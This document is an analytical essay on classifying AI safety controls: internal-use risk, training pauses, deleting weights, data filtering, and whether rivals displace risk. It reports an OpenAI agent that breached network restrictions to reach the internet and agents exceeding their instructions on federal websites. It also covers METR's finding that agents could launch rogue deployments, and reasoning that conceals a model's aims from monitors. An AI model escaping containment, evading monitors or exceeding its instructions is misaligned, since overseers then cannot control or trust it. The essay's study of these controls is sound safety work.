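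These incidents are weak evidence of how often models misbehave in ordinary use. Both sets of Claude tests involved hacking tasks, and the testers had switched off the safeguards that come with the public models. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly for signs of internet access, and found no incidents of similar severity beyond its original four. Still, none of the harm in the Claude tests required a member of the public to use the model, so an analysis that started at release would have missed it.

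### Risks from internal use

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic expects sabotage by misaligned models to become a concern first in models that AI companies use themselves. A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misalignment is less likely to lead to catastrophe through external use than through internal use. A model used widely inside the company may help train its successor, and could influence how that successor turns out. It may also produce some of the evidence that staff use to decide whether the successor is safe. A model that helps a customer write marketing emails has no such opportunity.

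Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged this risk "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models in use in summer 2025. Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, examined the new rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

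The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, though it redacted nothing.

A model's limited ability is not a control, because nobody put it there to prevent harm, and it may not last beyond the next training run. In the reactor example from process safety, the equivalent would be relying on a weak reaction when the company plans to use a stronger one next year.

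A separate risk report by METR (2026) also suggests that this margin is not large. METR concluded that agents in use inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which they would run without the company's permission. Anthropic also has at least one unreleased model, "Model 2", that scored higher than Mythos 5 at substituting for the company's researchers, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

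#### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can see little of how companies oversee internal use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company and drew on much greater access than the October review had. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. The reason is understandable, but readers have to take much of the argument on trust.

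The redactions matter because METR did not fully agree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic's own rules also cover internal models less fully than public ones. Its regular Risk Reports must cover every publicly deployed model, but they must cover an internal model only if Anthropic decides that its risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. For models that could automate AI research, the policy recommends that the whole industry adopt internal controls strong enough to stop even a company's chief executive from getting around the rules, but Anthropic does not promise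 to do this alone.

Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objected that a separate compliance framework the company wrote has no binding provisions on internal deployments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic may monitor its internal models well and keep the details confidential, but an outside analyst should not give it much credit for safeguards that nobody independent can check.

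### The case for starting at release

There is a good argument for starting an analysis at release if the concern is misuse by the public. Members of the public generally cannot misuse a model until they have access to it, and release enormously increases the number of people who might try.

Suppose that one person in ten million would seriously try to make a biological weapon if a model could help. A developer with 5,000 staff would expect to employ 0.0005 such people, or one for every 2,000 companies of that size. If it released the model to 100 million users, none of whom it had interviewed, it would expect ten among them. These figures are only illustrative, but there are 20,000 times as many users as staff.

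Anthropic's reporting rules partly follow this logic. The risk of someone using a model to make chemical or biological weapons does not by itself bring an internal model into a Risk Report, but misalignment and automated research can. Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the company's overall policy had so far come into force mainly to address serious misuse by people.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Research on safety cases has often started with deployment. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note that an influential framework by Clymer and colleagues deliberately concentrated on deployment decisions, although Clymer's team said developers could adapt it to decisions about continuing training.

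Feakins and colleagues think this is too narrow. They compare a frontier model with an aircraft engine, which is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, not just because it passed its final tests. A developer could change the training data or methods to limit a model's knowledge of weapons. It could also carefully consider whether to adopt a new design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read. The developer makes these choices before it decides about release.

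Both sides have a point, because they are describing different tasks. Release is a sensible place to start when estimating how many members of the public could misuse a model, but a poor one when listing the controls, since NIOSH found that the strongest controls are usually simplest and cheapest at the design stage. Theft is an exception for the estimate, because someone who steals the weights and puts them online gives the public access without any release.

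### Writing a usable hazard statement

A hazard statement should be specific enough that two people who disagree about AI would still put a given control in the same place. It needs four parts:

- **Source:** the hazard itself.
- **Event:** what would have to happen for it to do so.
- **People harmed:** who would suffer, and how.
- **Boundary:** which models, organisations and stages the analysis covers.

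These parts match the steps of ordinary risk management, which identifies the sources of risk, the events they could lead to and the consequences. Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically, so the event is probably the part that needs the most work.

The following form of words is enough for most purposes:

> *Source* could lead to *event*, which would harm *people* by *type of harm*. The analysis covers *boundary*.

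"Releasing the model could be dangerous" is a bad hazard statement. It names a decision instead of a source of harm, and doesn't specify what could happen or who could be harmed. It also makes withholding release look like a complete solution, because release is the only danger it mentions.

A better one would be:

> Our new model can find flaws in widely used encryption. A thief or employee with access to its weights could use it to break that encryption and expose people's bank and medical records. This analysis covers every copy we control, from the first checkpoint that can find such flaws until the copies are deleted, but not other developers' models.

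This statement lets the company sort its options without much argument. Forgoing the training run removes the hazard within the boundary, but withholding release does not, because the thief and the employee can still get at the weights. Better locks on the servers make theft less likely but do little about an employee who already has access. Deleting the weights also removes the hazard, if the company can show that it has found every copy.

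## Deciding whether forgoing a training run is elimination

If a developer forgoes a training run, the model's weights never exist, so nobody can steal, misuse or release them. Within the developer's own boundary, that looks like the top of the hierarchy. But safety professionals disagree about what to call a decision not to do something. Some call it elimination, while others call it avoidance and give it its own level. There is also a serious argument that it isn't a control at all.

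The label matters because the US military standard exempts an accident from a risk rating only if its hazard is no longer present. A developer that can call a cancelled run or a two-week pause "elimination" gets credit that it could never get by safeguarding a finished model.

### The case for calling it elimination

Elimination leaves nothing to guard against. Forgoing a training run fits that description because a model that was never trained needs no locked servers, staff vetting or overnight monitoring, all of which can fail.

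Jensen counts never creating a hazard as a way of eliminating it. Suppose one factory uses a solvent printer for a year, then scraps it and moulds the part numbers into the plastic, while another factory moulds the numbers from the start. If elimination covered only hazards that already exist, only the first factory would have eliminated anything, even though its workers breathed solvent for a year and the second factory's workers never did. Similarly, a developer that trains a dangerous model and then deletes it should not rank above one that foresaw the danger and didn't train it.

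This is a good argument about rank, but the comparison is not exact. Both factories still produce numbered housings, while a developer that forgoes a run may have nothing to replace the missing model.

### The case for calling it avoidance

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a vocabulary of risk management in 2009, known as Guide 73, that keeps the two ideas apart. BCMpedia's *Risk Treatment*, a glossary entry for business-continuity managers, reproduces its seven ways of treating a risk:

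- avoid the risk, by not starting the activity behind it or by stopping it
- take on more risk in order to pursue an opportunity
- remove the source of the risk
- change the likelihood
- change the consequences
- share the risk with someone else, for example through insurance
- keep the risk, as an informed decision.

Not starting an activity comes first on the list, and removing the source of the risk comes third. Fraunhofer's *Risk Treatment*, a glossary page from the German research organisation, gives the same seven options from a 2014 information security standard. The wording is almost identical, so the second list adds little independent support, but ISO evidently meant the two options to stay separate.

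At Bhopal, making the pesticides without methyl isocyanate or not making them at all would have protected the neighbours from the gas equally well, but only the first would have left farmers with the pesticides. Anyone weighing the options needs to see that difference, and calling both "elimination" hides it.

The American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP) goes further and ranks avoidance above elimination. In its *3 Steps to Treating Your Organizational Risks* (2019), the hierarchy generally starts with avoidance, followed by elimination, substitution, engineering controls, warnings, administrative controls and protective equipment. Under this ranking, forgoing a training run is avoidance, which is preferable to elimination.

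Neither source is enough to support the whole argument. ISO's list puts taking on more risk second, so it is not a ranking. The ASSP article is a short practical guide and gives no reason for putting avoidance above elimination. It also lists "discontinue the activity" separately from "avoid the risk", whereas ISO treats not starting an activity and not continuing it as one option.

Other definitions of avoidance are much broader. The Business Continuity Institute's definition, as quoted by BCMpedia, includes finding a more acceptable alternative. A Philippine definition on the Fraunhofer page includes doing the activity in a completely different way, so the moulded part numbers would count as avoidance. According to ISO's own notes, people sometimes use "risk elimination" for any treatment that deals with negative consequences. These terms are used too loosely to settle the question, but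 the distinction between removing a hazard and giving up an activity is useful.

### The case that it is not a control

A third view is that controls presuppose an activity, so forgoing the activity is not a control. *Controlling risks*, guidance from British Columbia's workplace safety agency, WorkSafeBC, gives the example of first responders, who cannot eliminate their risks by choosing not to enter a burning building and so rely on engineering controls, administrative controls and protective equipment. WorkSafeBC uses the example to explain why controls often work best in combination, and does not discuss whether staying outside would count as a control. But the example suggests an objection to counting it as one, because a fire crew that stayed outside would be safe but would not be doing its job.

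The objection applies well beyond fires. People use the hierarchy to find a less harmful way of doing something they have reason to do. If "don't do it" is an acceptable answer, it always ranks first, so the hierarchy gives no guidance. The safest airline, for example, would be one that never flies. Success also becomes hard to measure, because accidents per million flights can't be calculated for an airline with no flights.

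If simply not training a model counts as elimination, a developer could also describe a dozen frightening models that it never intended to train and claim a dozen eliminations. Nobody would praise a bakery's managers for eliminating the danger just because the bakery has never trained a frontier model.

A forgone training run should count as elimination only if the developer had a real plan for the run and the means to carry it out, and dropped the plan because of the hazard. A budget, reserved computing time and preparatory experiments would all be good evidence of the plan and the means, but a press release would not.

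The objection about the job is harder to answer, and much depends on how broadly one describes the job. In WorkSafeBC's own example of elimination, a business stores stock at lower heights so that workers don't have to climb ladders. The climbing stops completely, but workers still stock the shelves. Forgoing an activity can therefore be a control when the activity is part of a larger task.

A developer can usually serve its customers and carry on its research without a particular training run, by using the models it already has, whereas a fire crew often can't rescue someone without entering the building. The objection would be stronger for a model that offered the only realistic way to do something urgent, such as finding a flaw in encryption before an attacker does.

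### The mirror-bacteria precedent

Mirror bacteria are a test case for the claim that not making something is never a safeguard. They would be living cells built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Nobody has made one, and in December 2024 a group of scientists called on their colleagues not to, because immune systems might not recognise the bacteria and natural predators might not keep them in check. In the worst case, they could spread through people, animals and plants.

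The scientists asked that the organism not exist, because a single escape might be impossible to reverse. To make the work safer, they could have asked instead for better laboratories or stricter rules on access, which are the normal controls for dangerous microbes. It would be strange not to count the organism's absence as a control when a sealed laboratory would count as one.

The rule that controls presuppose an activity is fair for a fire crew, whose duty requires the activity, but not for researchers who are free to study something else. Much of the underlying chemistry also has uses that don't require a living mirror cell, so researchers can give up the cell without giving up the field, just as a developer can forgo one model without giving up AI.

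The precedent is less helpful on the choice between elimination and avoidance. The call left room to reconsider if strong evidence showed that mirror life would not be so dangerous, so it depends on later decisions. It also needs support from every capable laboratory, because any one of them could still make the organism. A frontier developer is in a weaker position than the biologists were in 2024. Nobody had come close to making a mirror bacterium then, whereas several companies already train frontier models, and a rival may go ahead anyway.

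The comparison is also limited because the biologists could describe a specific organism and a specific mechanism of harm, while a developer deciding whether to start a training run has to forecast what the model will be able to do. If the forecast is wrong, the developer could forgo a harmless model or train a dangerous one.

### Four questions to ask of any decision

Each of the three positions is right about something. Calling a forgone run elimination captures how completely the hazard disappears, and calling it avoidance captures what the developer gives up. The sceptics are right to ask what the developer would otherwise have done. Four questions keep these matters separate:

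1. Is the stated hazard gone?
2. Does it stay gone without further decisions?
3. Within what boundary?
4. Does the activity continue?

The word "stated" in the first question refers to a written hazard statement. The answer depends on that statement because the same decision can remove one of the five hazards from the previous section but not another. A decision that only makes the hazard smaller or less accessible belongs lower in the hierarchy.

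The second question is whether people must act to bring the hazard back or must keep acting to hold it off. It comes from NIOSH's reason for the order of the levels, which is that the best controls need the least continuing human effort. A developer can always change its mind about a training run, but if it cancels the run and everyone forgets about it, no model appears. A run that is only paused until Monday will start again then unless someone acts to stop it.

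The third question keeps a developer from claiming to have eliminated more than it controls. A company may be right that it has eliminated a model from its own servers, but it can rarely support the claim that it has eliminated that kind of model everywhere.

The fourth question addresses what is lost by forgoing the run. "The activity" should mean training and using the model in the hazard statement, because a broader activity, such as "doing AI research", would continue under almost any decision. If the activity has stopped, the label should include the word "avoidance" to show readers that someone has given something up.

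The table applies the questions to five decisions. The hazard is a developer's new model that could give a person with basic technical training serious help in making a biological weapon.

| Decision | Is the hazard gone? | Does it stay gone without further decisions? | Within what boundary? | Does the activity continue? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never training | Yes | Yes, until someone decides to train | The developer's own model | No, it never starts | Avoidance, as complete as elimination |
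| Postponing | For now | No, because the run is still planned | The developer's own model | It starts later | Temporary avoidance |
| Pausing a run | Only if no checkpoint has the capability yet | No, because the run is due to restart | The paused run | It stops, then restarts | Temporary avoidance |
| Deleting the weights | Yes, if no copy survives | Yes, unless someone trains the model again | Copies the developer can find | No, for this model | Elimination and avoidance |
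| Filtering the training data | Only if tests show that the capability is missing | Only if nobody can put the knowledge back | The filtered model | Yes | Elimination if complete, otherwise a smaller hazard |

A developer can achieve elimination, avoidance or both. Successfully filtering its data counts only as elimination, because the developer still has a model to use. Withdrawing a model ends the activity and so counts as avoidance, but the source remains on a server unless the developer also deletes the files, which achieves elimination too.

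Forgoing a training run is therefore most accurately called avoidance. Ranking it below elimination for the developer's own hazard would be perverse, as the two factories show. There is also no good reason to rank it above elimination, since both leave the developer with no hazard to guard against, and avoidance usually gives up more because the benefits are lost too. ASSP's order makes sense as a reminder to ask early whether an activity is worth starting, but not as evidence that avoidance protects people better.

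### Never training, and training later

A decision never to train a model lasts only as long as the developer upholds it. Cancelling a run is less permanent than demolishing a chemical plant's storage tank, because the developer usually still has the chips, data and staff. New management could approve the same run in an afternoon, although training would still take weeks or months, which would give employees, directors or regulators some time to object.

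A written policy can make the decision harder to reverse, but the developer usually writes the policy as well. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* and *Version 2.2* (both 2025) describe the original 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety and security measures keep the risks acceptable. This is conditional avoidance, because the developer holds back only until its other controls are good enough.

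Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate, even where the policy does not require a pause (Anthropic, 2026). This freedom lets managers respond to a danger that the policy's drafters missed, but it does not protect against managers who would prefer to carry on. By July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4, at least its ninth version in under three years, so an analyst who gives credit for a promise should say which version contains it and check that the promise is still in force.

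Postponing a training run is a weaker control than deciding never to do it, and its benefit is easy to overrate. Suppose a model would be used for three years, with a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in each year. The chance of at least one accident over those three years is about 3%. If the developer starts training a year late and changes nothing else, the model is still used for three years and the chance is still about 3%, but any accident would happen a year later.

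If the developer spends the year on better containment, which halves the annual chance to 0.5%, the chance over three years falls to about 1.5%. The containment accounts for all of that improvement, so an analyst should credit it at its own level in the hierarchy and treat the delay as what made the containment possible. If the developer would have built the same containment without a delay, the delay still helped by keeping the model out of use until the work was complete.

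Delay can also reduce the risk by giving the world time to prepare, for example by letting hospitals stock a new vaccine or banks replace weak encryption, but the world may instead become less prepared. A developer that claims credit for waiting should say what it expects to change in the meantime and who is working on it.

### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training twice in 2026. Both pauses interrupted expensive work, and after each one the company resumed training behind stronger barriers.

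#### The pause announced in August

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the first pause to the July breach of Hugging Face's systems and to preliminary evidence about Astra, a model then in development. The evidence indicated that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal rules for dangerous capabilities.

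Right after the breach, OpenAI halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed each type of work separately. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. This pause lasted two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, often using real software tools.

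The pause was partial, and parts of it lasted longer than the two weeks. When OpenAI described it on 18 August, the largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold while the company carried out smaller runs and tests. A significant number of Astra workloads were also waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety and alignment research given priority.

OpenAI made several changes before and during the restart:

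- Programs that run code written by a model now need stronger isolation from the rest of the company's systems.
- New network controls should prevent one compromised component from giving a model access to the internet.
- Monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The company had previously concentrated on the work it considered riskiest.
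- If the monitoring reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

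These changes fall at different levels of the hierarchy. The isolation and network barriers are engineering controls. The automated detectors are too, until they raise an alarm. The response then depends on people judging the alarm correctly and acting in time. The detectors may also miss things. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted research showing that a model's written reasoning, which is part of what the detectors examine, does not always reflect its real aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make such concealment less likely.

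#### The pause in September

On 20 September an AI agent in a training run reached the public internet when it was supposed to search a stored, offline copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) described how the agent tried other routes after its search tool returned irrelevant results, found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI acknowledged that its safety case had relied on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

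OpenAI stopped the affected run and later extended the pause to all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and to any use of them with tools. It promised not to resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI was also reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites.

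Reinforcement learning and internal use of the frontier models resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the incident. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reported that OpenAI had barred internet access for frontier training and begun a campaign to find weaknesses a model could use to escape. Three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, announced they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

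#### What the pauses removed

If the hazard is a model that acts harmfully during training, a pause removes it for as long as the run is stopped, because a model that isn't running can't attack anyone. Similarly, switching off a factory machine to fit a guard is useful, but it doesn't count as eliminating the blade, which is still there when the machine is switched back on.

The pauses did much less against other hazards. The checkpoints remained on OpenAI's servers, so pausing training could not remove the danger of theft. The September pause also covered testing and tool use, but only for the most capable models. It did not cover older models or frontier models without tools.

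Neither pause removed the hazard for good, and OpenAI did not claim that either had. According to Condon, the company told reporters that it expected to "hit pause" again. From 1 October, protection depended on the new barriers and on people noticing if those barriers failed. The September incident is a reason for caution about such barriers, because it happened only a month after OpenAI announced stronger network isolation. The vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood found are another reason, although a good inspection is meant to find weaknesses.

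In a more permanent part of its September response, OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved in the incident, even though the reward system had correctly penalised the behaviour, as IANS reported. This decision is avoidance with no restart date. It is elimination only if the company also deletes the checkpoints, because a half-trained model may already be able to use a computer well.

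The conditions for a restart matter more than the length of a pause. A pause with an end date lapses whether or not anyone has fixed the problem, while one that lasts until someone has shown the run to be safe keeps it stopped by default. OpenAI moved towards the second kind on 28 September, during the pause, when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It described full safety cases as an aspiration and accepted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met its conditions for restarting, which makes the pause hard for outsiders to rely on.

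### Deleting the weights

Deleting a model is closer than a pause to what most people mean by elimination, because it removes an existing hazard and leaves nothing to guard. In ISO's vocabulary, deletion removes the source of the risk. It also counts as avoidance, because the developer stops using the model.

It is hard to prove that every copy of a model is gone. A large training run produces many checkpoints. Engineers may keep backups in another building, load copies onto the computers that answer users' requests, or make compressed versions that run on cheaper hardware. A cloud provider may hold some of these. If a developer deletes 199 of 200 copies, it has made theft slightly harder but has not eliminated the hazard, because one copy is enough to run the model.

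A convincing claim of deletion therefore needs an inventory that was started before training, when there was nothing to lose track of, and checked by someone outside the team that built the model. That check is an administrative task and can go wrong like any other, but it has to succeed only once, whereas a rule about access has to keep working.

Even perfect deletion does not remove copies that a thief has taken or the developer has published. It also does not undo what people learned from the model, such as an attack method that it found and a researcher wrote down. The developer may also have used the model's output to train a smaller one, which could retain some of the dangerous capability. A hazard statement that covers "every copy of the weights" would miss the smaller model, so the statement should also cover any models derived from the original.

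The recipe, meaning the code, training data and notes, usually survives too, so the developer can produce a similar model with another training run. Deletion still makes theft harder, because a thief would now need the recipe and a very large number of chips instead of a set of files. But the model stays deleted only while the developer sticks to its decision not to train it again, so the developer is in much the same position as one that never trained it.

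A company is likely to find it easier to keep a promise not to start a training run than a promise to delete a dangerous model afterwards. Weights become more valuable to the company as training goes on, and are worth most just after it has paid for the whole run. To keep a promise to delete, managers would have to destroy the weights at that point, rather than give up something they don't yet have. Deletion is still worth planning for, since tests sometimes reveal a danger that nobody forecast.

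### Filtering the training data

A developer may be able to remove a dangerous capability and still have a model. Before training, the developer can filter out documents such as detailed instructions for growing and spreading a pathogen, which gives the model less opportunity to learn the subject. In the Bhopal comparison, this is like making the pesticide without methyl isocyanate, whereas forgoing the run is like closing the pesticide business.

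If filtering the training data works completely, it is a strong form of elimination. The capability is absent from the weights, so neither a thief who copies the files nor an employee who ignores the rules can get it. By contrast, a model trained to refuse questions about pathogens may still contain the answers, and someone who gets past the refusal can reach them.

Filtering is seldom likely to be complete, because dangerous documents are rare and the data is vast. Suppose a developer has a billion documents, of which 10,000 would seriously help someone make a weapon. Its filter catches 99% of these and wrongly removes 0.5% of the harmless ones. These figures are only illustrative, but the sums come out as follows:

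- Dangerous documents that get through: 10,000 × 0.01 = 100
- Harmless documents lost: about 1,000,000,000 × 0.005 = 5 million

The model is still trained on 100 dangerous documents, and the developer has discarded 500 harmless documents for every dangerous one removed. Many of those harmless documents would probably be ordinary biology and medicine, which most closely resemble the dangerous material. A stricter filter would let fewer dangerous documents through but would remove more useful science.

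A developer cannot infer what the model can do from the number of documents the filter missed. A hundred might be too few for the model to learn anything useful, or a single one might contain complete instructions. The model might also work out some of the missing knowledge from textbooks that nobody would think of removing. So the developer should not claim elimination based on the filter's accuracy. It has to train the model and test it for the capability, ideally comparing it with an otherwise identical model trained on all the data. If the filtered model does worse but can still help, the hazard is smaller, and the measure counts as inherently safer design in its weaker sense.

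The capability can also come back after training. A user can paste a missing document into a conversation or connect the model to a search engine that finds it. Someone who holds the weights can train the model further on the material the developer left out. Filtering therefore protects best when the missing knowledge is hard to find elsewhere, and less when the instructions are easy to find and a novice mainly needs help understanding them.

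Filtering training data is poorly suited to removing some capabilities. A developer can identify and remove documents about a particular pathogen without much effect on the model's ability to write software. But finding flaws in encryption draws on general skill in mathematics and programming, and a developer that removed everything relevant would lose much of what makes the model useful. The useful property and the dangerous one are largely the same, as with petrol, which is both useful and dangerous because it burns. In such cases, the developer may have to choose between forgoing the model and building it with safeguards.

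## Counting the risk from developers who train anyway

A developer that forgoes training a dangerous model ensures that nobody can steal or misuse it, but the world may be no safer, because people who would have used the model may use a competitor's instead. This shift of use and risk to other developers is called displacement. A chemical plant also shifts risk when it replaces a large tank with frequent road deliveries, but displacement moves the risk to another company, whose safeguards the first company can't control or easily inspect.

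Suppose a company cancels a model that could find flaws in encryption. A criminal who hoped to use it has to wait if no other developer has such a model, but if a rival released one last month, the criminal can use that instead after a delay of perhaps an afternoon. Both cases count as "avoidance", since the company has kept the hazard out of its own operations, but the decision protects everyone else much more in the first case.

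### Anthropic's case against pausing alone

Before 2026, Anthropic's policy was to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. The company gave this up in its February rewrite because of a collective action problem, in which choices that make sense for each party separately add up to a bad result for everyone. Anthropic reasons roughly as follows in version 3.4:

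1. The risk to society depends on what all frontier developers do.
2. If one developer pauses to build safeguards, others may carry on with weak ones.
3. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace.
4. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit.

A pause by one developer alone could therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic accepts that this situation has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

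Anthropic's February announcement also said that acting alone is hard because the evidence of danger is ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. A company that paused on such evidence would struggle to persuade others to pause too.

The other reason is that some safeguards may be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A company that promised to wait for such security could wait years.

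Williams and Freund agree in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the collective action problem is real. They point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They were unhappy with the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not keep.

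The argument holds only if rivals are close enough to take over, their models are more dangerous, and the lost safety research matters. Any of these could be false in a particular case.

### What the critics reply

Nobody can predict rivals' reactions with much confidence, and people who tried in early 2026 did not do very well. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay from April 2026, quotes the commentator davidad, who thought voluntary slowdowns were no longer a plausible step towards an international agreement. It also quotes Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who said the company had misjudged what the environment would look like by then.

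Five months later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models, so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that both Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Favourable statements are weak evidence of what a company will do, but these make it harder to assume that every rival would treat a pause as a chance to race ahead.

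A pause may also be useful even if rivals catch up, because catching up takes time. If the next developer needs six months to build a similar model, the world has six more months to prepare. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider the objection that slowing down now speeds up progress later. They reply that a delay is then harmful overall only if the later rush outweighs the time gained. They were writing about a limit that all companies share. A pause by one developer gains less time, but the same test applies.

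If one company pauses, other developers might also follow. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would credibly signal that a company takes the risks seriously, and could push others to act. They don't expect the same reaction to a report in which a company admits that the risk is too high and explains why it is releasing the model anyway. A pause is more convincing because the company has to give something up.

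This has some precedent. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that now have one. But publishing a framework is much cheaper than stopping a training run. Some companies also adopted filters like Anthropic's against bioweapons requests, which is better evidence because filters cost money and annoy customers. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 are a poor test because they were short and followed security incidents at OpenAI itself.

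The most troubling reply is that every developer can use the same excuse. The April essay warns that pointing to worse companies could justify going ahead with almost any model, however risky, if stopping would be expensive. It adds that a company that endorses this reasoning makes others less willing to make sacrifices for safety. Williams and Freund similarly worry that other companies will weaken their promises and cite Anthropic as the reason. They also think Anthropic should push harder for regulation if collective action really is the problem.

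### A formula for displacement

A short formula makes it easier to see what each side has to believe. It uses four quantities:

- **u** is the expected harm from public use of the model.
- **w** is the expected harm from theft and internal use.
- **d** is the share of public use that moves to rivals if the developer holds back, from 0 to 1.
- **k** is the rivals' risk per use divided by the developer's own, so k = 2 means that each use of a rival's model is twice as risky.

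Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's severity multiplied by its likelihood. A one-in-100 chance of 1,000 deaths counts as ten deaths.

If the developer trains and releases the model, the total harm is u + w. If it trains the model but withholds it, w remains, because staff still use the model and thieves can still steal it. A share d of the public use moves to rivals. That use would cause harm of du if the rivals' models were exactly as risky, and causes dku if they are k times as risky. Subtracting the harm that remains from the original total gives the saving:

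(u + w) − (w + dku) = u − dku

Forgoing training removes w as well, so only dku remains.

| Decision | Harm that remains | Harm saved | The saving is positive when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train and release | u + w | None | Never |
| Train but withhold release | w + dku | u − dku | dk is less than 1 |
| Forgo training | dku | u + w − dku | dk is less than 1 + w/u |

Withholding release reduces harm by u(1 − dk), where u is the reduction if no use moves to rivals, d is the share of use that does move, and k is the risk of rivals' models relative to the developer's. If half the use moves, rivals' models have to be more than twice as risky before withholding does more harm than good. If rivals' models are no riskier than the developer's, withholding can't increase the harm, because d is never more than 1. Someone who argues that "they would do it anyway" has claimed that d is high but said nothing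 about k, so they have shown at most that withholding is pointless, not that it is dangerous.

Forgoing training always prevents w more harm than withholding release. It reduces total harm when u + w − dku is positive, which means dk < 1 + w/u. If theft and internal sabotage are the main dangers, w/u is large, so forgoing training can reduce total harm even when most customers move to riskier rivals.

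#### Adding the lost safety research

The formula so far leaves out the fourth step of Anthropic's argument. Let s be the harm that safety research would have prevented if the developer had trained the model. Forgoing training then saves:

u + w − dku − s

This is positive when dk is less than 1 + (w − s)/u. If the lost research matters more than theft and internal use (s > w), forgoing training can increase total harm even when dk is slightly below 1.

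Withholding release prevents much less research than forgoing training does, because the developer's own staff can still study the model. It may prevent some, since a company with fewer customers has less money for researchers. If that loss is negligible, forgoing training is better than withholding release whenever w is greater than s. The terms d and k drop out of this comparison because the public goes without the model either way.

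The collective action argument therefore contains two objections that need separate answers. The worry about riskier rivals applies equally to withholding release and forgoing training. The worry about safety research applies mainly to forgoing training, and a developer willing to accept w can address most of it by training the model and keeping it in-house.

It is easy to overstate s, which should include only research that needs this particular model and that nobody else would do. That excludes studies that would work just as well on last year's model and studies that a rival's safety team would have published anyway.

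#### Testing the universal excuse

The formula also shows that developers can't all be right when they claim that holding back would hand their users to someone more dangerous. Suppose there are only two developers. Each developer's k is the other's risk per use divided by its own, so its claim is true only if its k is greater than 1. The two values of k multiply to 1, so at most one of them can be greater than 1.

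With more than two developers, the one with the highest risk per use can't have a k above 1, since all its rivals are at least as safe. Displacement alone therefore can't make its decision to withhold a model harmful. However, no developer is likely to admit that it has the highest risk per use.

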